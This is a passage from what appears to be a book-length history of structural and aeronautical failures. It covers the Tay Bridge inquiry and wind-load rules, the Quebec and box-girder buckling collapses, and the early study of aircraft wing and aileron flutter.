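The members of the court were Henry Rothery, a lawyer and Commissioner of Wrecks; William Barlow, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers; and Yolland, by then chief inspector of railways. They appointed the engineer Henry Law to examine the ruins.

Law and other witnesses described poor work at the foundry. Some column walls were half an inch out of true. Workmen had filled holes in the castings with a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack, which looked like metal when rubbed with a stone. Henry Noble, who inspected the bridge after it opened, was a bricklayer. In October 1878 he heard ties rattling and hammered strips of iron into the loose joints without telling Bouch.

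The lugs were the weakest part. The founders had cast the bolt holes with a taper and nobody had drilled them straight, so each bolt pressed on one edge of the hole. David Kirkaldy, who ran a testing laboratory in London, pulled five ties with their lugs until they broke. They held 22.2 tons on average, and every one failed at a lug. Martin and MacLeod (2004), in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited*, calculate that the same lugs with straight holes would have held 59 tons. An off-centre load bends the lug as well as pulling it, and this multiplies the greatest stress by

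1 + 6*e*/*c*,

where *c* is the thickness of the lug and *e* is the distance of the load from its middle. To reduce 59 tons to 22.2, the load would have to be off centre by only 28 per cent of the thickness, which they consider likely with such a steep taper.

The court's experts also calculated how much wind would tip a tower over. If the tower stays in one piece, it tips when the wind's turning effect exceeds that of the weight holding it down:

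*pAh* = *Wb*/2,

where *p* is the wind pressure, *A* the area it acts on, *h* the height of the middle of that area, *W* the weight and *b* the width of the base. The train made matters worse, because the wind on its sides did more to overturn the tower than its weight did to hold it down. According to Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, the experts put the critical pressure at about 35 pounds per square foot.

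But this calculation assumed that the bracing would hold. Law thought the loads in the ties were too complicated to work out. William Pole and Allan Stewart, working for Bouch's side, estimated them anyway. The Open University's *Pole and Stewart report* converts their result for a pressure of 30 pounds, with a train on the bridge, into a pull of about 22.5 tons on a tie. Kirkaldy's lugs broke at almost exactly that load, so the bracing could have failed before the wind was strong enough to tip an intact tower.

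Benjamin Baker, another engineer called by Bouch, argued that the wind had been much weaker. He examined walls, windows and signal cabins near the bridge and concluded from the lack of damage that the pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds. The court replied that those places were more sheltered than the high girders.

All three members agreed that the bracing and its fastenings had been too weak for the gale. In a separate report, Rothery also called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and mainly blamed Bouch. Yolland and Barlow thought that assigning blame was outside their instructions. Yolland's letter of 1869 also put him in an awkward position, and *Court of Inquiry Findings* cites the legal writer Robert Shiels, who concluded that Yolland's membership made the inquiry procedurally defective.

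Yolland and Barlow also disagreed with Rothery about the remedy. They found that engineers had no accepted rule for wind pressure on railway structures and asked the Board of Trade to establish one, while Rothery wanted engineers to set the rule themselves. The Board appointed a commission of five, including Yolland, Barlow and the physicist George Stokes.

### Fifty-six pounds per square foot

The commission, which reported in 1881, had to connect two kinds of wind record. Observatories measured the average speed over an hour by counting how many miles of air passed in that time. Some also had a small spring-mounted plate that recorded the greatest pressure of the wind. The commissioners compared the two records at Bidston, near Liverpool, and found that in high winds the greatest pressure was close to *V*²/100, where *V* is the average speed over the hour.

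| Rule | Speed used | Pressure given | Result at 75 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton, 0.005*V*² | speed at one moment | pressure at that moment | about 28 pounds per square foot |
| Commission, 0.01*V*² | average over an hour | greatest pressure during the hour | about 56 pounds per square foot |

The commission told engineers to design railway bridges for 56 pounds per square foot. By Smeaton's rule, a wind of about 106 miles an hour produces that pressure, so the two rules agree if the strongest gust is 1.4 times as fast as the hourly average. The difference between 28 and 56 was therefore an allowance for gusts. On top of this allowance, the commission required a safety factor of four, or two where only the weight of the structure resisted overturning.

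The Tay disaster clearly led to this rule, since the court had asked for one. But the commissioners took a pressure measured on a small plate and applied it to entire bridges, as if the strongest gust could strike every part at once.

### Baker's boards and Stanton's plates

Baker had to design for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot when he and John Fowler took over the Forth crossing, with its two main spans of 1,700 feet each. He wanted to know whether a gust could cover a span that large. On the island of Inchgarvie, in the middle of the crossing, he set up a board of 300 square feet beside two gauges of 1.5 square feet each. Over several years, the large board generally recorded about two-thirds of the pressure on the small ones.

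The size of gusts explains most of the difference. A gust a few feet across can cover a small gauge but only part of a large board. If the pressure is 40 pounds on a quarter of the board and 20 on the rest, the average is 25. A bridge is longer than the board, so it is even less likely to receive the greatest pressure everywhere at once. Airy was right to expect a lower average over a long span, but Baker's readings did not justify a figure as low as 10 pounds for the Tay.

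Baker's boards could not show whether Smeaton's constant was correct, because the wind was never steady. Thomas Stanton, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, studied the constant separately in the early 1900s. He first held small plates in the steady air current of a wind tunnel and found a pressure of about 0.0027*V*². He then mounted plates of 25 to 100 square feet on an outdoor tower and got about 0.0032*V*², with little difference between the sizes. This suggests that Baker's large board read low because the wind across it was uneven, and that its area had little effect in itself.

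Smeaton's constant was therefore more than 50 percent too high. At 75 miles an hour, Stanton's outdoor figure gives 18 pounds, while Smeaton's gives 28. Engineers who put an hourly average speed into Smeaton's rule had been making two errors that partly cancelled, because the constant overstated the pressure and the average left out the gusts.

### Ferrybridge and the statistics of gusts

Designers were still averaging wind speeds over too long a period in the 1960s. On 1 November 1965 a gale brought down three of the eight cooling towers at Ferrybridge C power station in Yorkshire and damaged the other five. Each tower was a thin concrete shell about 375 feet high. The designers had used wind speeds averaged over a minute, although a gust of a few seconds is long enough to load a shell of that size. They had also relied on wind-tunnel tests of a single tower. The real towers stood in two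 rows, and all three that fell were in the downwind row, where the front row had made the air more turbulent.

These errors were more dangerous because the designers had applied the safety factor after subtracting the weight of the tower from the wind load. Wind pulls up on the windward side of a tower, while the weight of the concrete holds it down, and the steel reinforcement carries only the difference. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 80, which leaves 20 for the steel. If the wind pressure is 20 per cent higher than expected, the pull rises to 120 and the steel must carry 40. That increase in pressure, which requires a wind only about 10 per cent faster, doubles the load on the steel and uses up a safety factor of two. The 1881 commission had avoided this problem by applying its factor to the wind before subtracting the weight.

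A better way to calculate gust loads already existed. In 1961 the Canadian engineer Alan Davenport had published a method that treats wind as a steady average plus random fluctuations. Because pressure depends on the square of speed, a fluctuation of 15 per cent in speed changes the pressure by about 30 per cent. The greatest load in an hour is then roughly

average load × (1 + *gr*),

where *r* is the typical size of the fluctuations in load, as a fraction of the average, and *g* allows for the strongest of the many gusts in the hour. It is usually between 3 and 4.

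With *g* at 3.5 and *r* at 0.3, the greatest load on a small plate is about twice the average. A large surface catches strong gusts in some places and weak ones in others. If it covers four equal areas where the wind fluctuates independently, *r* falls by half, to 0.15, and the greatest load is about one and a half times the average. Baker saw this effect at Inchgarvie. Davenport worked out *r* from measurements of how strong gusts are at different frequencies and how far across the wind they extend. He added a term for gusts near the structure's own frequency, which make it sway.

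An engineer could use this method to calculate the load on a structure unlike any built before, which was impossible with a single figure such as 56 pounds. The theory predated the Ferrybridge collapse by four years, but the collapse gave engineers a strong reason to use gust speeds. The British wind code of the early 1970s set a shorter gust for small structures than for large ones.

### Wind or fatigue at the Tay

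Martin and MacLeod used a computer model of one of the towers to argue that wind alone could have brought down the Tay Bridge. Bouch had anchored the columns only to the top two courses of masonry. In the model, with a train on the bridge, the windward columns begin to lift in a wind of about 53 miles an hour, which puts more load on the ties. The ties fail at 66 miles an hour if they are as weak as the weakest that Kirkaldy tested, or at 68 if they have average strength. Photographs taken after the collapse show masonry lifted on the windward side, as the model predicts.

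Lewis and Reynolds think that passing trains had already cracked many of the lugs by fatigue. Painters who worked on the bridge in the summer of 1879 described it swaying so much that water spilled from a pail when a train was still half a mile away. Enlarged photographs show lines on a broken lug that resemble the marks of a crack growing in stages, and about six other lugs are only partly broken. Lewis and Reynolds accept that the gale contributed to the collapse but believe the bridge was already failing. The photographs are hard to check because many of the broken castings shown at the inquiry were lost in the bombing of London in 1940.

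Martin and MacLeod replied that trains had caused only about 74,000 vibrations, whereas a similar modern cast iron survives about a million reversals at 47 per cent of its breaking load. They estimated that gusts had used up 7 per cent of the lugs' fatigue life. Lewis and his colleague Colin Gagg objected in 2011 that thick Victorian castings may have had a much lower fatigue limit. In *Fatigue Theory*, Martin raised his estimate of the damage from gusts to 16 per cent of the fatigue life, or 62 per cent if the limit was 33 per cent of the breaking load. He also raised his estimate of the number of vibrations from trains to 370,000. His estimates still fall short of the damage needed for failure, but they depend heavily on the properties of iron that nobody tested for fatigue.

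The two sides also disagree about the strength of the wind, partly because of gusts. Lewis and Reynolds accept Baker's figure of 15 pounds. Witnesses' descriptions suggest that the storm reached force 10 on the Beaufort scale. Martin and MacLeod gave 28 pounds for the upper end of force 10, and Martin later gave 65 pounds for a force 10 wind with gusts included.

The higher figure is a problem for the wind explanation because observers near Dundee recorded winds of force 8 or 9 52 times during the bridge's life, and the gusts in many of those gales should also have exceeded 68 miles an hour. The bridge may have survived them because the wind came from another direction, no train was crossing, or the bridge was stronger then. The court thought earlier gales had strained the bridge, and Martin accepts in *Wind Theory* that fatigue could have contributed, although he does not think it is needed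 to explain the collapse.

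## Buckling in bridges, from Quebec in 1907 to the box girders of 1970

Buckling under compression brought down the half-built Quebec Bridge in 1907 and wrecked four steel box-girder bridges between 1969 and 1971, whereas the lugs of the Tay Bridge had broken under tension. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler had published a formula for column buckling in 1744.

### Euler's formula and what it leaves out

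Take a straight column of length *L* with hinged ends, under a load *P*, and push its middle sideways by a small distance *w*. The load now acts off-centre and bends the column with a moment of *Pw*. If the column bows into half a sine wave, its stiffness resists with a moment of π²*EIw*/*L*² at the middle, where *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. The two balance when

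*P* = π²*EI*/*L*².

The size of the bow cancels out, so the buckling load does not depend on it. Below this load the column springs straight again, and above it the bow grows. A column twice as long buckles at a quarter of the load.

The strength of the metal does not appear in the formula, which is why it fails for short columns. Dividing by the cross-sectional area gives the buckling stress,

π²*E*/(*L*/*r*)²,

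where *r*, the radius of gyration, measures how far the metal lies from the centre line. A steel column with *L*/*r* = 100 buckles at about 30,000 pounds per square inch, roughly where the bridge steel of 1907 began to yield. A stockier column yields before it reaches Euler's stress. The formula also assumes that the column is perfectly straight, that the load runs exactly down its centre, and that the column is solid.

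Builders usually made large bridge members from several deep, narrow ribs set side by side and joined by diagonal bars, called lacing or latticing. If the lacing fails, the ribs slide lengthwise past one another and each bends almost independently, like the pages of a paperback.

Friedrich Engesser had published corrections for both yielding and lacing. He was a German railway and bridge engineer who became a professor at Karlsruhe, as Gere and Timoshenko (1997) recount in *Friedrich Engesser*. In 1889 he proposed replacing *E*, for stresses beyond the elastic limit, with the lower stiffness that the metal has at that stress. In 1891 he allowed for the flexibility of the lacing:

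*P* = *P*ₑ/(1 + *P*ₑ/*K*),

where *P*ₑ is Euler's load and *K* is the column's stiffness against the sliding of its ribs. If *K* equals *P*ₑ, the column buckles at half of Euler's load.

Ludwig von Tetmajer of Zurich used experimental results to account for yielding. In January 1889 he fitted a straight line to American tests of wrought-iron columns too stocky for Euler's formula. In June 1891 a railway bridge at Münchenstein, near Basel, collapsed under a train, killing more than seventy people. Tetmajer had published his line two years before that accident, which some accounts credit with exposing the limits of Euler's formula.

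### Quebec, August 1907

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with a span of 1,800 feet, the longest in the world. Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company in Pennsylvania designed it, and Theodore Cooper, a consulting engineer in New York, approved the design. Cooper allowed stresses of up to 24,000 pounds per square inch under the most extreme loading. In its *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), the Royal Commission judged these stresses higher than any established by past practice.

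Szlapka had to estimate the weight of the bridge before he could choose the size of its parts. Heavier parts increase the load, so a designer normally recalculates until the assumed weight agrees with the weight calculated from the drawings. Nobody at Phoenix did this, and Cooper did not check. Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, when workers had already put six panels of the southern shore arm in place. He estimated that the extra weight would raise the stresses by 7 to 10 per cent, and he let the work continue. The commissioners thought this mistake alone would have justified condemning the bridge.

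In August 1907 inspectors found bends in several of the lower chords, the compression members along the bottom edge. Cooper's inspector, Norman McLure, believed the chords had bent after they were installed. John Deans, the chief engineer of Phoenix, blamed the workshop, and Cooper suspected a beam had struck them. On 27 August McLure measured chord A9-L, near the main pier, and found one rib 2¼ inches out of line, up from ¾ inch a little over a week before.

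McLure went to New York to tell Cooper, while the men at the bridge kept building. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed Phoenix to add no more load. Deans read the message at about three in the afternoon and took no action before McLure arrived. The bridge fell just after Deans and his colleagues had decided to wait until morning. The collapse took about 15 seconds, and only 11 of the 86 men at work survived.

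### Why the lacing failed

Chord A9-L was 57 feet long and had four ribs with a total area of 781 square inches. Its *L*/*r* was only 34.7, which gives an Euler stress of almost 250,000 pounds per square inch. The actual stress on 29 August was about 18,000, three-quarters of the specified maximum. Even with Engesser's allowance for lacing, a rough calculation from the chord's dimensions gives a buckling stress of about 90,000. The lacing was probably stiff enough to prevent elastic buckling of the whole chord, but it was too weak for the force it had to carry.

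That force came from small misalignments. If the load *P* runs at a slight angle θ to the chord, it has a sideways component of

*V* = *P*θ,

with θ in radians, and the lacing has to carry it. The commissioners calculated that the most heavily loaded bar took 0.54 of *V*. In tests, the riveted ends of such bars began to slip steadily at about 50,000 pounds, which corresponds to a *V* of about 92,600 pounds. The chord was carrying 14 million pounds, so the critical angle was 92,600 ÷ 14,000,000 = 0.0066, or 4½ inches over its length. The bends measured on 27 August implied an even larger angle in one part of the chord. The commissioners suggested that the ribs' own resistance to bending had relieved the bars for a time, but they called the explanation tentative, since nobody knew exactly where the load ran.

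Tests on models supported them. In November 1907 Phoenix loaded a one-third-scale copy of the chord, and the rivets of its lacing failed without warning at about 27,000 pounds per square inch. The commissioners then tested a shorter model with two ribs and lacing about twice as strong, and this time the ribs yielded, at 37,000. The comparison was imperfect, because the second model had no weak inner ribs and the small plates in both models were stronger than those in the bridge.

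The engineers who built the replacement bridge thought the failure had instead begun at joints in the lower chords. Phoenix had left these joints partly open during construction, so the load pressed on the edges of the steel. The two explanations partly overlap, because the commissioners also thought that movement at the joints had tilted the load.

### What the profession did not know

The commissioners asked how large a lattice bar the available formulas would have required. Ludwig Prandtl, a professor at Göttingen, had published a method in December 1907, four months after the collapse. (His doctoral thesis of 1899 had dealt with the sideways buckling of beams, the probable cause of the Dee Bridge failure.) Engesser then wrote to the same journal to point out his own earlier work. The commissioners applied these and other methods to chord A9-L:

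| Method | Net area of one lattice bar (square inches) |
|---|---|
| Engesser | 7.04 |
| Prandtl, with two assumptions about the column's load | 3.50 and 5.88 |
| Prichard, an American engineer | 3.78 |
| Keelhoff, a professor at Ghent | 2.64 |
| *Modern Framed Structures*, an American textbook | 0.75 to 3.36 |
| Bar in the bridge | 1.15 |

Szlapka had used a version of the textbook method, the only one American engineers generally knew. The commissioners calculated that his version, correctly applied, would have required only 0.37 square inches. He used his judgment to make the bars larger, but he never compared the method's results under different assumptions, which would have shown how unreliable it was.

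He could not have relied on tests either. The commissioners found 176 relevant tests of built-up columns, but the largest column had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, and most were of wrought iron, which bridge builders no longer used. They concluded that engineers could build a safe bridge of this span, but only by using considerably more metal than they would need if they understood steel columns better. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) also criticized structural engineers for neglecting such experiments for twenty-five years while adopting a new metal and new shapes.

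Charles Schneider, an engineer who reviewed the design separately for the Canadian government, disagreed about the lacing. He believed engineers could calculate its stresses accurately enough to design lacing that let a column reach its full strength. He also found that stronger lacing would not have made the lower chords adequate for the specified loads.

American engineers began testing larger columns soon afterwards. Arthur Talbot and Herbert Moore at the University of Illinois measured strains in lattice bars and found sideways forces of about 1 to 3 per cent of the column's load. The American Society of Civil Engineers set up a committee on steel columns, and the Bureau of Standards carried out tests for it. Later codes commonly required lacing to resist a sideways force of 2 or 2.5 per cent of the load. By the commissioners' figures, the Quebec lacing would have broken at about 0.8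 per cent of the load in a straight chord.

Engesser's theory of laced columns was sixteen years old when the bridge fell, so the accident did not produce it. But the designers could not have settled the design by reading more widely, because published methods gave answers that differed by a factor of nine. The collapse gave engineers a reason to pay for the missing measurements.

### Four box girders

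After the Second World War, engineers used welding to build bridges as box girders, hollow steel beams with thin walls. Long stiffeners welded to the walls kept them from bending, and plates called diaphragms crossed the inside of the box. In Britain, designers often applied old codes to these slender structures without reviewing them, according to *Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* (2018). Four bridges buckled during construction, about thirty years after the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Some engineers consider that interval typical between major bridge failures.

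| Bridge | Date | Deaths | Part that buckled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Danube Bridge, Vienna | November 1969 | none | bottom plates of the box |
| Milford Haven, Wales | June 1970 | 4 | diaphragm over a pier |
| West Gate, Melbourne | October 1970 | 35 | top plates, at a bolted joint |
| Koblenz, Germany | November 1971 | 12 or 13 | bottom plate, at a welded joint |

In Vienna, the builders had just joined the two halves of the bridge in the middle but had not yet lowered its supports to relieve the stresses left by construction. As the deck cooled that evening, it added compression to the bottom plates.

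At Milford Haven, the builders were extending the box outwards from a pier. The whole weight of the overhanging part passed into the pier through one diaphragm, which was too thin and too poorly stiffened for the load.

The builders of the West Gate Bridge assembled one span as two half-width boxes side by side. When they tried to join the boxes, one was about 4½ inches higher than the other. They weighed the higher box down with concrete blocks, and its top plate buckled. To flatten the buckle, they removed bolts from a joint so that the plates could slide. The neighbouring plates could not carry the extra load, and the span collapsed.

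At Koblenz the stiffeners stopped short of a joint to let a welding machine pass. Workers bridged the gaps with pieces of steel but did not fasten them to the plate underneath, so a strip of plate was left without support and buckled. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers gives the number of deaths as 12, while other accounts give 13.

### How a thin plate carries load

George Bryan, the Cambridge mathematician who worked on boiler flues, had also calculated the buckling of flat plates in 1891, with ships in mind. For a long plate with both edges supported, the buckling stress is

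σ = 4π²*E*/[12(1 − ν²)] × (*t*/*b*)²,

where *t* is the thickness, *b* the width between supports and ν the amount by which the metal narrows when stretched. Consider a steel plate 10 mm thick and 600 mm wide, with *E* = 210,000 megapascals (MPa; one is about 145 pounds per square inch) and ν = 0.3. It buckles at about 211 MPa. Halving the distance between stiffeners would raise that to 844 MPa, which is more than the yield stress of ordinary bridge steel.

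A plate can carry more load after it buckles, because its supported edges stay nearly straight. As the middle bows, it sheds load to the strips beside the edges. In 1932 Theodore von Kármán, who was studying the thin skins of aircraft, proposed treating the buckled plate as a narrower flat one that carries the yield stress right across. He estimated this effective width as

*b*ₑ/*b* = √(σ/σ_y),

where σ_y is the yield stress. For the same plate in steel that yields at 355 MPa, this is √(211/355) = 0.77, so about 77 per cent of the width is effective. The plate begins to buckle at a load of about 1.27 meganewtons but can carry 1.64 before it fails.

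Those figures assume a perfectly flat plate. George Winter of Cornell University loaded real plates and found lower strengths. The modern form of his correction reduces the effective width in this example to 64 per cent, and the maximum load to about 1.36 meganewtons.

### Bent plates and locked-in stress

Welding leaves stresses in a plate before it carries any load. The hot metal beside a weld shrinks as it cools, but the cold metal around it resists. The strip near the weld ends up in tension, often close to its yield stress, and the rest of the plate is in compression. Suppose that tension at 355 MPa occupies 60 mm of the plate's 600 mm width. The other 540 mm must balance it with a compression of

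355 × 60 ÷ 540 ≈ 39 MPa.

The plate would then begin to buckle when the load added only about 170 MPa, instead of 211.

Welding also bends the plates. The effect of such flaws depends on what the structure can carry once it starts to buckle. In the 1930s, experimenters had found that thin cylinders squeezed from the ends could collapse at a third of the calculated load or less. Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, explained how this could happen in his doctoral thesis at Delft in 1945. He followed the load just past the buckling point. If it keeps rising, as in a single flat plate, a small flaw does little harm. If it falls, the flawed structure never reaches the ideal buckling load. For many symmetrical structures of this kind, the loss is

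1 − *P*/*P*ₑ ≈ *c*(δ/*t*)^⅔,

where *P* is now the greatest load the flawed structure can carry, *P*ₑ the ideal buckling load, δ the size of the flaw, *t* the wall thickness and *c* a constant. A flaw one-eighth as large still causes a quarter of the loss, so careful manufacture alone cannot remove the problem.

A box girder can have this weakness even though a single plate does not. The plate may buckle between its stiffeners, or the whole panel may buckle, stiffeners included. A designer trying to save steel may choose dimensions that make both happen at about the same stress. But once the plate buckles locally, it supports the stiffeners less well, and the whole panel can fail early. Arie van der Neut, also at Delft, published an analysis of this interaction in 1969. Koiter had written his thesis in Dutch, and NASA did not publish an English translation until 1967.

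### The Merrison rules

The British government announced an inquiry in November 1970, three weeks after the West Gate collapse. Its terms of reference covered both the design rules and the methods of erection (Hansard, 1970). Alec Merrison, a physicist, chaired the committee. After its first rules for checking existing bridges appeared in 1971, the government partly closed 42 bridges and delayed work on 61 others. The minister told Parliament that the risk to bridges in service was slight (Hansard, 1971).

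The committee's method was to assume that each stiffener already had a bow. A bow of δ grows under load to

δ/(1 − *P*/*P*ₑ),

where *P*ₑ is again the ideal buckling load. At half that load, a bow of 3 mm becomes 6 mm. The designer calculated the bending stress that resulted, allowed for residual stress from welding, and kept the total within the strength of the steel. Separate workmanship rules limited the bow that a fabricator could leave in the finished panel, so the designer's assumption became something an inspector could measure.

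*Box Girder Bridges*, a review that covered the West Gate, Milford Haven and Koblenz bridges, found that nobody could predict or control the exact shape of large thin plates during construction, so calculations for perfectly flat plates were an unreliable guide. The Merrison rules were a practical answer to this problem because they only required keeping the shape within a limit, not predicting it.

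The mathematics was mostly old. Bryan's formula dated from 1891 and von Kármán's from 1932, and British engineers had calculated the growth of an initial bow in the 1880s. Bridge designers mainly lacked measurements of how much real welded panels bent and how strong they were. Researchers at Imperial College in London built model boxes, measured their bows and residual stresses, and loaded them until they collapsed. Calculations that used the measured flaws agreed well with the tests. The work on interacting forms of buckling was closer to new theory, but van der Neut's analysis predated the British collapses.

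Some engineers disliked the rules. Articles in *The Guardian* questioned their validity in 1972, and Imperial College issued a rebuttal, according to Hansard (1972). A member of Parliament asked what would be left of the box girder's economic advantage once the committee had finished. The committee's final report appeared in 1973, with interim design and workmanship rules in an appendix.

Investigators from CIRIA, a British construction research body, later measured residual stress more exactly by attaching strain gauges to the Milford Haven bridge as workers completed it. Stresses in some panels were well above the average across the section, partly because workers had forced parts to fit. But *Residual Stresses in a Steel Box Girder Bridge* concluded that these local peaks should not weaken the whole girder if its parts could deform enough in compression without losing their strength. The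 British bridge code of 1982 took account of these results.

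## Aircraft flutter, 1916 to 1960

The bridge plates in the last chapter buckled under steady loads. An aeroplane's wings and tail must be light, which makes them flexible, so they can also fail through flutter, a self-excited vibration. Unlike buffeting, which is shaking caused by turbulent air, flutter can start in smooth air once the aircraft exceeds a certain speed, and it can break a wing within seconds.

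### The Handley Page tail

In 1916 the tail of a large British bomber built by Handley Page began to shake violently in flight. The shaking probably began on the O/100 model. Kitplanes' aerodynamics column, *Wind Tunnel*, identifies the aircraft as the O/400, but according to Wonders of World Aviation's *How luxurious air liners were developed from early Handley Page bombing aircraft*, the O/100 appeared at the end of 1915 and the O/400 was developed from it. The fuselage was a wooden frame covered in fabric, and it twisted so easily that the tail rolled 15 degrees each way. Frederick Lanchester, a car maker and aerodynamicist, investigated for the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics and gathered that pilots found the experience "terrifying".

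Lanchester reported that the wobble set in at certain critical flight speeds. He concluded that the tail was exciting its own vibration rather than being shaken by the engines. The left and right elevators, the hinged surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, had separate cables to the cockpit, so each could move without the other. When the fuselage twisted, the elevators lagged behind, one swinging up and the other down, and the air pressing on them twisted the fuselage further. The cure was to join the two elevators with a stiff tube, so that one's tendency to swing up cancelled the other's tendency to swing down.

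Leonard Bairstow and Arthur Fage of the National Physical Laboratory analysed the shaking mathematically in the second part of the same report. They wrote one equation for the twisting of the fuselage and another for the swinging of the elevators, and calculated when a small disturbance would grow. This was probably the first theoretical analysis of flutter. The bomber's shaking prompted the work, but the method was already in use. Bairstow had been applying a theory of aeroplane stability by George Bryan, the mathematician who had worked on boiler flues and flat plates.

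### How two motions draw energy from the air

The same reasoning works for a wing. Take a slice of wing on two springs, one that resists rising and falling and another that resists twisting about an axis running along the wing. Let *h* be the height of the axis above its resting position and *θ* the nose-up twist, with two primes for acceleration. The equations of motion are

*m*(*h*″ − *xθ*″) + *Kh* = *L*

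*Iθ*″ − *mxh*″ + *Tθ* = *eL*.

In the first equation, *m* is the mass of the slice, *Kh* is the pull of the bending spring and *L* is the change in lift. The centre of mass lies a distance *x* behind the axis, so a nose-up twist lowers it, which accounts for the term in *xθ*″.

In the second equation, *I* is the slice's resistance to being spun about the axis, and *Tθ* is the resistance of the twisting spring. The term *mxh*″ links the two motions. When the wing accelerates upwards, the mass behind the axis lags and tips the nose up. The lift acts a distance *e* ahead of the axis, so it also twists the nose up.

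To a first approximation the extra lift is proportional to the twist and to the square of the airspeed *V*:

*L* = *AV*²*θ*,

where *A* depends on the air density and the size of the wing.

Now suppose both motions repeat at the same frequency, with sizes *H* and *Θ*, and the rise lags behind the twist by an angle *φ*. Over one cycle the lift gives the wing an energy of

π*AV*²*HΘ* sin *φ*.

If the wing rises and twists in step, *φ* is zero. The lift pushes the wing along from the middle to the top of its travel but resists it equally on the way back, so the wing gains no energy. If the rise lags the twist by a quarter of a cycle, the nose is up whenever the wing is rising and down whenever it is falling, so the lift always pushes in the direction of motion.

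The motions fall out of step when the airflow brings their frequencies together. Lift ahead of the axis works against the twisting spring, which slows the twisting vibration as speed increases. Consider a wing whose centre of mass is a tenth of its chord (its width from front to back) behind the axis, with the lift acting a fifth of the chord ahead. Its radius of gyration about the axis is a quarter of the chord. Without any link between the motions, it would bend at 5 cycles per second and twist at 10. The equations then give these frequencies:

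| Airspeed, as a share of the critical speed | Lower frequency (cycles per second) | Higher frequency (cycles per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| 50 per cent | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| 90 per cent | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 100 per cent | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Above the critical speed the equations have a solution in which the rise lags behind the twist and both motions grow.

A real wing also loses energy to the air. As it rises, it meets the airflow at a smaller angle, which reduces the lift and opposes the motion. For a given vibration, this loss is roughly proportional to the airspeed, while the energy the wing can gain is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so the gain can exceed the loss as the aircraft accelerates. A wing that could only rise and fall would only lose energy, so flutter of this kind needs at least two degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving.

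The equations also suggest how to prevent flutter. Doubling the twisting stiffness *T* in the example raises the critical speed by 59 per cent. Moving the centre of mass forward to the axis makes *x* zero, so *h* drops out of the second equation. Rising and falling then no longer twists the wing, and the flutter disappears in this simplified model. The equations, like Euler's formula for columns, do not include the strength of the material, so a wing that passes every load test can still flutter.

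### Balance weights and the 1928 report

Ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wing tips that roll an aircraft, can flutter much as the bomber's elevators did. In the Netherlands, A. G. von Baumhauer and C. Koning studied this flutter after the wings of a Van Berkel seaplane vibrated violently in flight. Frazer (1929), in *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, believed that the theory of wing oscillations began with the paper von Baumhauer and Koning gave at an international congress in 1923. They showed that engineers could prevent flutter by mass balancing, which means adding weight ahead of the hinge until the aileron's centre of mass lies on or near the hinge line. The aileron then no longer swings when the wing moves up or down.

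Kitplanes explains that the weight should also be near the tip of a tail surface, because a weight near the root hardly moves when the fuselage twists and so does little good. Small errors can undo the balance. Some V-tailed Beechcraft Bonanzas began to flutter well below their maximum permitted speed after owners had them repainted, because the new paint was thicker and added weight behind the hinges. One pilot felt only a mild vibration, put his aircraft away without inspecting it, and later found extensive damage.

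By the mid-1920s, faster aircraft had made wing flutter a common problem. *Flutter of Death*, a 1927 newspaper report, describes British experiments in which pilots wearing parachutes dived at more than 200 miles an hour to produce and study the vibration. The investigators already suspected the ailerons, and researchers in the United States and the Netherlands were also working on the problem.

Robert Frazer and W. J. Duncan at the National Physical Laboratory published the main British study, *The Flutter of Aeroplane Wings*, in 1928. They tested simplified models in a wind tunnel to find out which motions fluttered, and gave designers cautious, detailed advice. They also made the calculations much easier. An exact treatment needs partial differential equations, because a wing bends by a different amount at every point along its span. Frazer and Duncan instead assumed that the wing kept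 the same bent shape and that only the size of the bend changed. If the shape is (*y*/*s*)², for example, where *y* is the distance from the root and *s* is the length of the wing, the displacement of the tip gives the displacement everywhere else.

The flutter specialists Garrick and Reed, quoted in a bookseller's description of the report (Alembic Rare Books, *The Flutter of Aeroplane Wings*), considered this assumption of "semirigid modes" an important concept. The assumption reduced the problem to ordinary differential equations like the pair above. The research was a response to a growing number of incidents in service rather than to a single disaster.

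### The Puss Moth break-ups

Of about 285 de Havilland Puss Moths built, nine broke up in flight between October 1930 and June 1933. The Puss Moth was a small cabin monoplane with V-shaped struts bracing its wings. *Aircraft Accident Investigation at ARL* (Kepert, 1993) lists accidents in seven countries. One killed Bert Hinkler, an Australian airman who had flown the same aircraft alone across the South Atlantic.

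A British committee first checked whether the wings were too weak. The wings easily met the required strength, which was 5.5 times the normal load upwards and 2.75 times downwards. The committee then considered the rudder, which had fluttered on some aircraft in Canada. It decided that rudder flutter did not adequately explain the crashes, partly because the last two aircraft to crash had balanced rudders and their wreckage showed no sign that the tail had failed in the air.

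The broken wings were better evidence. The spars, the main beams running along each wing, had snapped in several places, and broken struts inside the wings had pushed through them, which suggested that the wings had been racking back and forth. A V-shaped strut also holds a wing less firmly against twisting than the usual arrangement with four attachments. The researchers tested a quarter-scale wing in a wind tunnel and found a critical flutter speed of 170 miles an hour. Slack in the aileron controls and looser attachments to the fuselage each lowered that speed.

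The committee concluded that flutter of the wings and ailerons was the most probable cause. Australian investigators had suspected wing flutter after the first crash and recommended the usual remedy, balance weights on the ailerons, but Kepert reports that the last seven aircraft already had them. The weights may have been inadequate, and one was missing from the wreckage of an aircraft that crashed in New South Wales. De Havilland later fitted improved weights, and the break-ups stopped.

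Bairstow and Fage published a mathematical theory of flutter in 1916, and Frazer and Duncan published theirs two years before the first Puss Moth broke up. Kepert therefore can't be right to credit the accidents with the first mathematical analysis of flutter, in a report by Frazer, Duncan and A. R. Collar. The accidents did lead to a recommendation that engineers check the effects of flexibility on every new design, by calculation or experiment. Previously, designers could satisfy the authorities with a strength test.

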